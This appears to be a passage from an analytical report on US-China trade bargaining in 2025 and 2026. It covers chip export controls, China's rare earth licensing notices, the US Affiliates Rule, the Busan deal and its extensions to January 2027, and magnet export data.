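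Trump came close to confirming this kind of restraint in November 2026, in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

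None of these reports describes a promise to China, or a licence that MOFCOM granted in return. The administration was holding back by choice and could stop doing so at any time, as it did on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. But MOFCOM could benefit without a promise, because its ability to slow magnet licences again gave American officials a reason to postpone anything that might provoke it.

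### Should export controls be negotiable?

The United States had historically kept national security export controls out of trade negotiations, especially those with China. Kurt Tong, a former US consul general in Hong Kong, told Bloomberg that the Biden administration's approach was non-negotiable. Its slogan was "small yard, high fences", meaning strict limits on a few technologies.

Trump had already made an exception in his first term. In May 2018, during trade negotiations, he moved at Xi's personal request to lift a ban on American sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote. The ban penalized one company for breaking US export rules, so relaxing it did not change what other Chinese firms could buy. Still, it showed Beijing that an appeal to the president could undo a Commerce Department decision.

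Geoffrey Gertz, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security and a former National Security Council official, thought the 2025 deal went further. He had no strong views on whether the restrictions on software, ethane and the rest mattered for security. He objected that Washington had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls", and that China and others "will keep on pushing this point". Once a government has traded one control, it can no longer refuse on principle to discuss the next and has to argue about what it would get in return.

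Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote after the H20 decision that China had been trying for more than 40 years to make these controls negotiable and that "they have finally succeeded." Washington asks allies to stop their companies from selling China products such as chipmaking machines, and Padilla worried that those governments would wonder why they should bear the cost if the United States might trade away its own restrictions.

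The administration replied that it had obtained only what China had already promised. Greer said the London talks were entirely about "getting to full compliance" with Geneva, and Lutnick presented the May restrictions as a way to make China comply. In an interview reported by Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu (2025), he called them "our countermeasures" and said the United States would lift them once the rare earths arrived. On this view, lifting restrictions that Washington had imposed as leverage set no precedent for lifting the older ones it had imposed for security.

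That is a reasonable defence of the London deal, which did leave the older chip controls alone. But BIS had told the software companies in writing that their sales posed an unacceptable military risk, and withdrawing the letters within six weeks makes the next such warning less believable. The defence also doesn't work for the H20, which the administration had restricted on security grounds in April, before China had made any promise in Geneva to enforce. When Bessent and Lutnick said in July that the chip was part of the bargain, they gave up the distinction between the two sorts of control, whether or not they were right about the facts. MOFCOM asked for further removals three days later.

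Yet if China has been asking for 40 years, as Padilla says, then new Chinese requests are weak evidence that the precedent did harm. Better evidence would be Washington agreeing to such requests more often. It apparently refused a request on memory chips but later agreed to allow a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200. Trump's outlook might explain that concession without the precedent, since he was willing to bargain over ZTE seven years earlier.

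### AI chip sales since December 2025

Reuters described the arrangement for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China as something Washington and Beijing had negotiated, and credited the 2025 summit and months of lobbying by Huang, but there is no public evidence that either government tied it, or the controls the US added in November 2026, to MOFCOM's rare earth licences. Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the United States began to consider applications case by case, with a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the country on their way to China. Washington approved ten buyers, but Beijing restricted imports, and in early November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia still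 sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had stopped, without giving a reason. Sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China remain banned, and on 19 November BIS extended its controls to advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. MOFCOM said the new rule departed from the two presidents' consensus and threatened unspecified countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the two presidents met the day the rule took effect and left the dispute over AI chips open.

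## What was exchanged after the October 2025 escalation, and is it still in force?

### Madrid and the rule that followed

The London deal restarted magnet shipments, but both governments kept looking for new leverage. On 12 September 2025, two days before the Madrid talks, BIS added more than 20 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, the register of foreign buyers that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The next day MOFCOM opened two investigations into American chips. One covered whether US manufacturers were dumping analogue chips, which handle signals and power in cars, chargers and factory equipment, by selling them in China at unfairly low prices. The other covered whether US chip policy, including the export controls, discriminated against China. While the delegations were in Madrid, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the country's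 antimonopoly law.

The investigations were useful to MOFCOM in much the same way as the licences. It could open one on its own authority, let it run for a year or more, and drop it without giving up much if the talks went well. The Madrid round produced a framework on TikTok but made no progress on the chip disputes.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which officials had been holding back since at least June. It extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. For example, if a listed Chinese chipmaker owns 60% of an unlisted testing company, an American toolmaker needs an Entity List licence under the rule to sell to the testing company, as it would for the parent. Before the rule, it usually didn't need one. Stakes are added together, so the rule also covers a company in which two listed firms hold 30% and 20%.

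Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms* (2025) gives an estimate of the number of affected companies in its headline, while MOFCOM said only "thousands". Either way, the rule affected many more firms than those on the list, and American exporters now had to find out who owned each Chinese customer.

### The announcements of 9 October

MOFCOM published its new controls ten days after the Affiliates Rule. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists six notices containing these controls. Nos. 55 to 58, issued jointly with the customs administration, covered superhard materials such as industrial diamonds, equipment for processing rare earths, lithium batteries and graphite anode materials, and five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium). With the seven added in April, 12 of the 17 rare earths were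 now controlled. No. 62 covered Chinese technology for mining and refining rare earths and making magnets.

No. 61 was the most ambitious because it applied to trade between other countries. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, required companies outside mainland China to get a licence from the ministry before shipping certain goods to one another. The goods were the magnet materials and thin-film targets that China already controlled, and any "parts, components, and modules" containing the magnets. A foreign-made item was covered if the listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. The notice also covered listed goods made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology, and Chinese-made goods that a foreign buyer wanted to send to a third country.

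MOFCOM set out in advance how it would treat applications:

- It would in principle refuse exports to foreign military users, and for any use that could improve "military potential".
- It would in principle also refuse companies on its control list and watchlist, and subsidiaries in which such a company held 50% or more.
- It would decide case by case if the goods were for developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, or memory chips with 256 or more layers. The same went for the equipment and materials used to make or test such chips, and for research on AI with potential military uses.

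Processors for phones and data centres are well within the 14-nanometre limit, so nearly every leading chipmaker would have come under case-by-case review. The chipmakers' suppliers would have had to tell MOFCOM what they were shipping and for whom, and approval would have been possible but not guaranteed.

### One motor under No. 61

Suppose a German company makes a motor that positions silicon wafers inside a chipmaking machine, and sells it for €2,000 to an equipment maker in Japan. The motor's magnets contain €5 worth of Chinese dysprosium, or 0.25% of the price, which is above the €2 threshold. The neodymium in the magnets is probably worth more, but it doesn't count because it is not a listed element. The German company would have to apply to MOFCOM for permission to ship the motor to Japan. The Chinese version of its documents would be binding, and it would have to give the Japanese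 buyer a declaration of the 0.25% share. If the machine was for making 14-nanometre logic chips, MOFCOM would review the sale case by case.

If the Japanese company then built the motor into a €10,000 module with no other Chinese rare earths, it would recalculate the share. The share would fall to 0.05%, and the module could leave Japan freely. A complete lithography machine costing €200 million would need €200,000 worth of listed Chinese rare earths to reach the 0.1% threshold, which is hard to imagine. The rule would therefore have affected mainly magnets, motors and other parts, and much less the expensive machines that contain them. That would still have been enough to disrupt the machine makers, who need the parts.

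### Whose idea was it?

Most of this has an American precedent. Under the US "de minimis" rule, a foreign-made product can need an American licence if controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value, usually 25% for shipments to China. Another US rule covers goods made abroad with American technology. The 50% ownership test matches the one in the US Affiliates Rule, and Washington's 2022 chip controls also set a threshold for logic chips at about 14 nanometres. Defending the new controls on 12 October, MOFCOM pointed out that the lowest American de minimis threshold is 0%. It also said the US control list has more than 3,000 items, compared with about 900 on its own.

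The ministry was less straightforward about the timing of the controls. It called them a normal step in refining China's export control system, prompted by the military uses of medium and heavy rare earths, and said it had notified other governments beforehand. But it then complained that in the 20 days after the Madrid talks the United States had blacklisted more Chinese entities, issued the Affiliates Rule and pressed ahead with port fees on Chinese ships, actions that would be irrelevant if the controls were routine.

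In Washington's view, the Affiliates Rule was a pretext for China's plan. President Trump wrote on 10 October that China had obviously devised the plan years earlier, and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer later called it a power grab over global supply chains.

MOFCOM probably had much of the package ready beforehand, since six notices, with lists of alloys and a template for compliance declarations, are a lot to draft in ten days. But it could still choose when to publish them, and the Affiliates Rule is the most likely reason it chose 9 October.

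Trump also threatened to add a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and to control exports of all "critical software" from 1 November. The threatened software controls were much broader than the May restriction on chip design programs, which the United States had lifted in July as part of a deal with China.

### Two accounts of one deal

The negotiators settled the main terms in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, and Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. MOFCOM published its account of the terms that day. The White House published a much longer account, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations*, on 1 November.

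| Subject | MOFCOM, 30 October | White House, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| China's controls of 9 October | China suspends them for one year | China suspends them worldwide; no end date |
| Affiliates Rule | The US suspends it for one year | The US suspends it for one year from 10 November |
| Port fees | Both sides suspend them for one year | The US suspends its fees for one year; China removes its countermeasures |
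| Tariffs | The US removes a 10% tariff and suspends another of 24% for one more year | The same, with the suspension lasting to 10 November 2026 |
| Licensing of rare earths since April | No mention | General licences that mean "de facto removal" of the controls |
| Gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | No mention | General licences for these too |
| Chinese investigations of US chip companies | No mention | China ends them |
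| Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker | A general reference to "individual cases" | China lets exports from its Chinese plants resume |

Both accounts describe an exchange in which each side suspended most of the measures it had introduced since the Madrid talks. The most far-reaching part of China's package, the clauses of No. 61 on foreign-made goods, was not due to take effect until 1 December 2025, so the German motor never needed a licence. By postponing those clauses, Beijing got relief from the US Affiliates Rule, which had already been in force for six weeks.

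The disagreement over the April controls matters more for carmakers. According to the White House, China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. MOFCOM promised only to suspend the measures of 9 October. The separate April licensing requirement, set out in Announcement No. 18, remained in force. On 1 December 2026, the newsletter Global Rift reported in *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* that exporters still needed licences for the seven elements.

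A general licence helps a buyer by removing the wait before each order, but MOFCOM decides which exporters get one and can suspend or revoke it. The licences were also hardly a new concession, because China's 2024 regulation already provided for them. On 12 October, before the Kuala Lumpur talks, MOFCOM had said it was considering them as a way to ease trade with all countries. "De facto removal" describes what Washington hoped the licences would do, and MOFCOM never adopted the phrase.

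### Gallium, Nexperia and the chip investigations

Gallium is used in radar and fast-charging electronics, and germanium in infrared lenses and fibre optics. In December 2024 MOFCOM issued a notice that in principle barred exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and tightened checks on graphite. It suspended those provisions in November 2025. American buyers could again apply for the ordinary licences that China has required for gallium and germanium since 2023. That is a real improvement on a ban, but it falls short of the removal of all controls "since 2023" that the White House described. Another clause of the notice, which bans dual-use exports to the US military, remained in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

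Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule also covered Nexperia. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took power over the company's main decisions. MOFCOM responded on 4 October by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers in several countries warned of production stoppages. Here too, the ministry kept the restriction after Busan but began to exempt shipments for civilian use.

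The White House said that China would end its antitrust and antidumping investigations of American chip companies. Beijing would be giving up little, as MOFCOM had opened its own investigations only seven weeks before the Busan meeting.

### Did supply improve?

On 18 December 2025 MOFCOM (2025) confirmed that it had approved "a number of" general licence applications from Chinese exporters, but gave no figure or destination. It was answering a question about European companies, so the reply does not establish that American buyers had received what the White House had announced.

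Customs data give a better idea, though they include magnets that need no licence. China sent 512 tonnes of rare earth magnets to the United States in August 2026, according to Financial Times figures in MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). That was 11 times the low of May 2025, but 13% less than a year earlier and 20% less than in July. The July total was therefore about 640 tonnes, barely more than the 619 tonnes of July 2025. After most of a year under the Busan terms, American buyers were getting roughly the same tonnage as under the London framework, before anyone had promised them general licences. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that China's total magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, but described the flow to the United States as "throttled".

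Washington believed that Beijing had not fully honoured its promise of uninterrupted supply. The consultancy Capital Economics thought China was slowing licence approvals and "appears willing to test the limits of the truce". The August figures only weakly support this, because exports to Germany, which had no such deal, fell even more, by 22%. It is more suspicious that exports to the United States stayed flat in a year when exports to the rest of the world hit a record. Weak American demand or large stocks could also explain this, though high prices make weak demand less likely.

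Exports of the raw materials also tightened. ANI's *China Rare Earth Export Value Jumps 61.1% in H1 2026* (2026) reported that China exported 6.4% less rare earth ore and metal by weight in the first half of the year than a year earlier, but earned 61.1% more from it. The average tonne therefore earned about 72% more, whether because prices rose or because the mix shifted towards costlier elements. *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (ПРАЙМ, 2026), from the Russian agency Prime, put the fall in volume for the year to date at 8.7% by October. These totals cover all destinations, so they do not show how MOFCOM treated American orders.

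Yttrium exports are better evidence, because all of them need a licence. Sputnik's Chinese service, relaying the Japanese agency Kyodo, reported in *中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026) that yttrium oxide exports to the United States roughly doubled in the first nine months of 2026, but remained below their earlier level because they had fallen so far in 2025. Exports to Japan fell from 887 tonnes to 18. China had tightened its controls on Japan in January, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, and said it wanted to stop Japan's "remilitarisation". The April licensing system could therefore still nearly cut off a large customer during a political dispute. The Trump administration also asked China to sell more to Japan, because American manufacturers depend on Japanese suppliers.

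### New measures during the truce

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. MOFCOM's account of the economic results, published on 16 May, did not mention rare earths. It said the two sides would continue to carry out their earlier agreements, and it mentioned American guarantees to supply aircraft engines and parts, which the United States had restricted a year earlier as leverage to get magnets. The account contained no matching Chinese assurance about magnets. Washington's complaint in September shows that it understood the earlier promises differently from Beijing.

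The truce did not stop either government from blacklisting companies. On 8 June the United States expanded its list of companies it links to the Chinese military. MOFCOM called this an "egregious act" and on 22 June imposed export controls on ten American companies, as CNA reported in *China imposes export controls on 10 US companies* (2026). The ten included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are both trying to build an American supply of magnets. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* described the step as largely symbolic for China's magnet exports but potentially harmful to American rare earth projects. That seems right, since these companies may still need Chinese materials and equipment to replace Chinese magnets.

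### The extensions to January 2027

The one-year suspensions were due to expire in November 2026. At their eighth round of talks in September, negotiators agreed to extend the Kuala Lumpur arrangements only to 10 January 2027 and to keep discussing a longer extension. MOFCOM said the short extension gave both sides time to assess how the arrangements were working, according to Xinhua's *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026).

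Both governments carried this out on 9 November. MOFCOM extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls to 10 January, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The United States did the same for the Affiliates Rule in BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS left the rule's text unchanged and said it would consider public comments on it in future rulemaking, so it has not given up the rule.

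China also extended its suspension of an export ban on 16 American entities, which it had blacklisted in April 2025. Chinese exporters must still apply for a licence to supply them, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The suspension therefore means that MOFCOM will consider requests it would otherwise refuse. On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027. Nine days earlier, BIS had announced its new rule on remote access to AI chips. MOFCOM had threatened countermeasures over that rule, but it did not let the gallium suspension lapse in response.

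Ng reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they let the suspensions lapse, the Affiliates Rule and No. 61 will both return after 10 January. MOFCOM could presumably apply No. 61's clauses on foreign-made goods at once, because their start date passed long ago.
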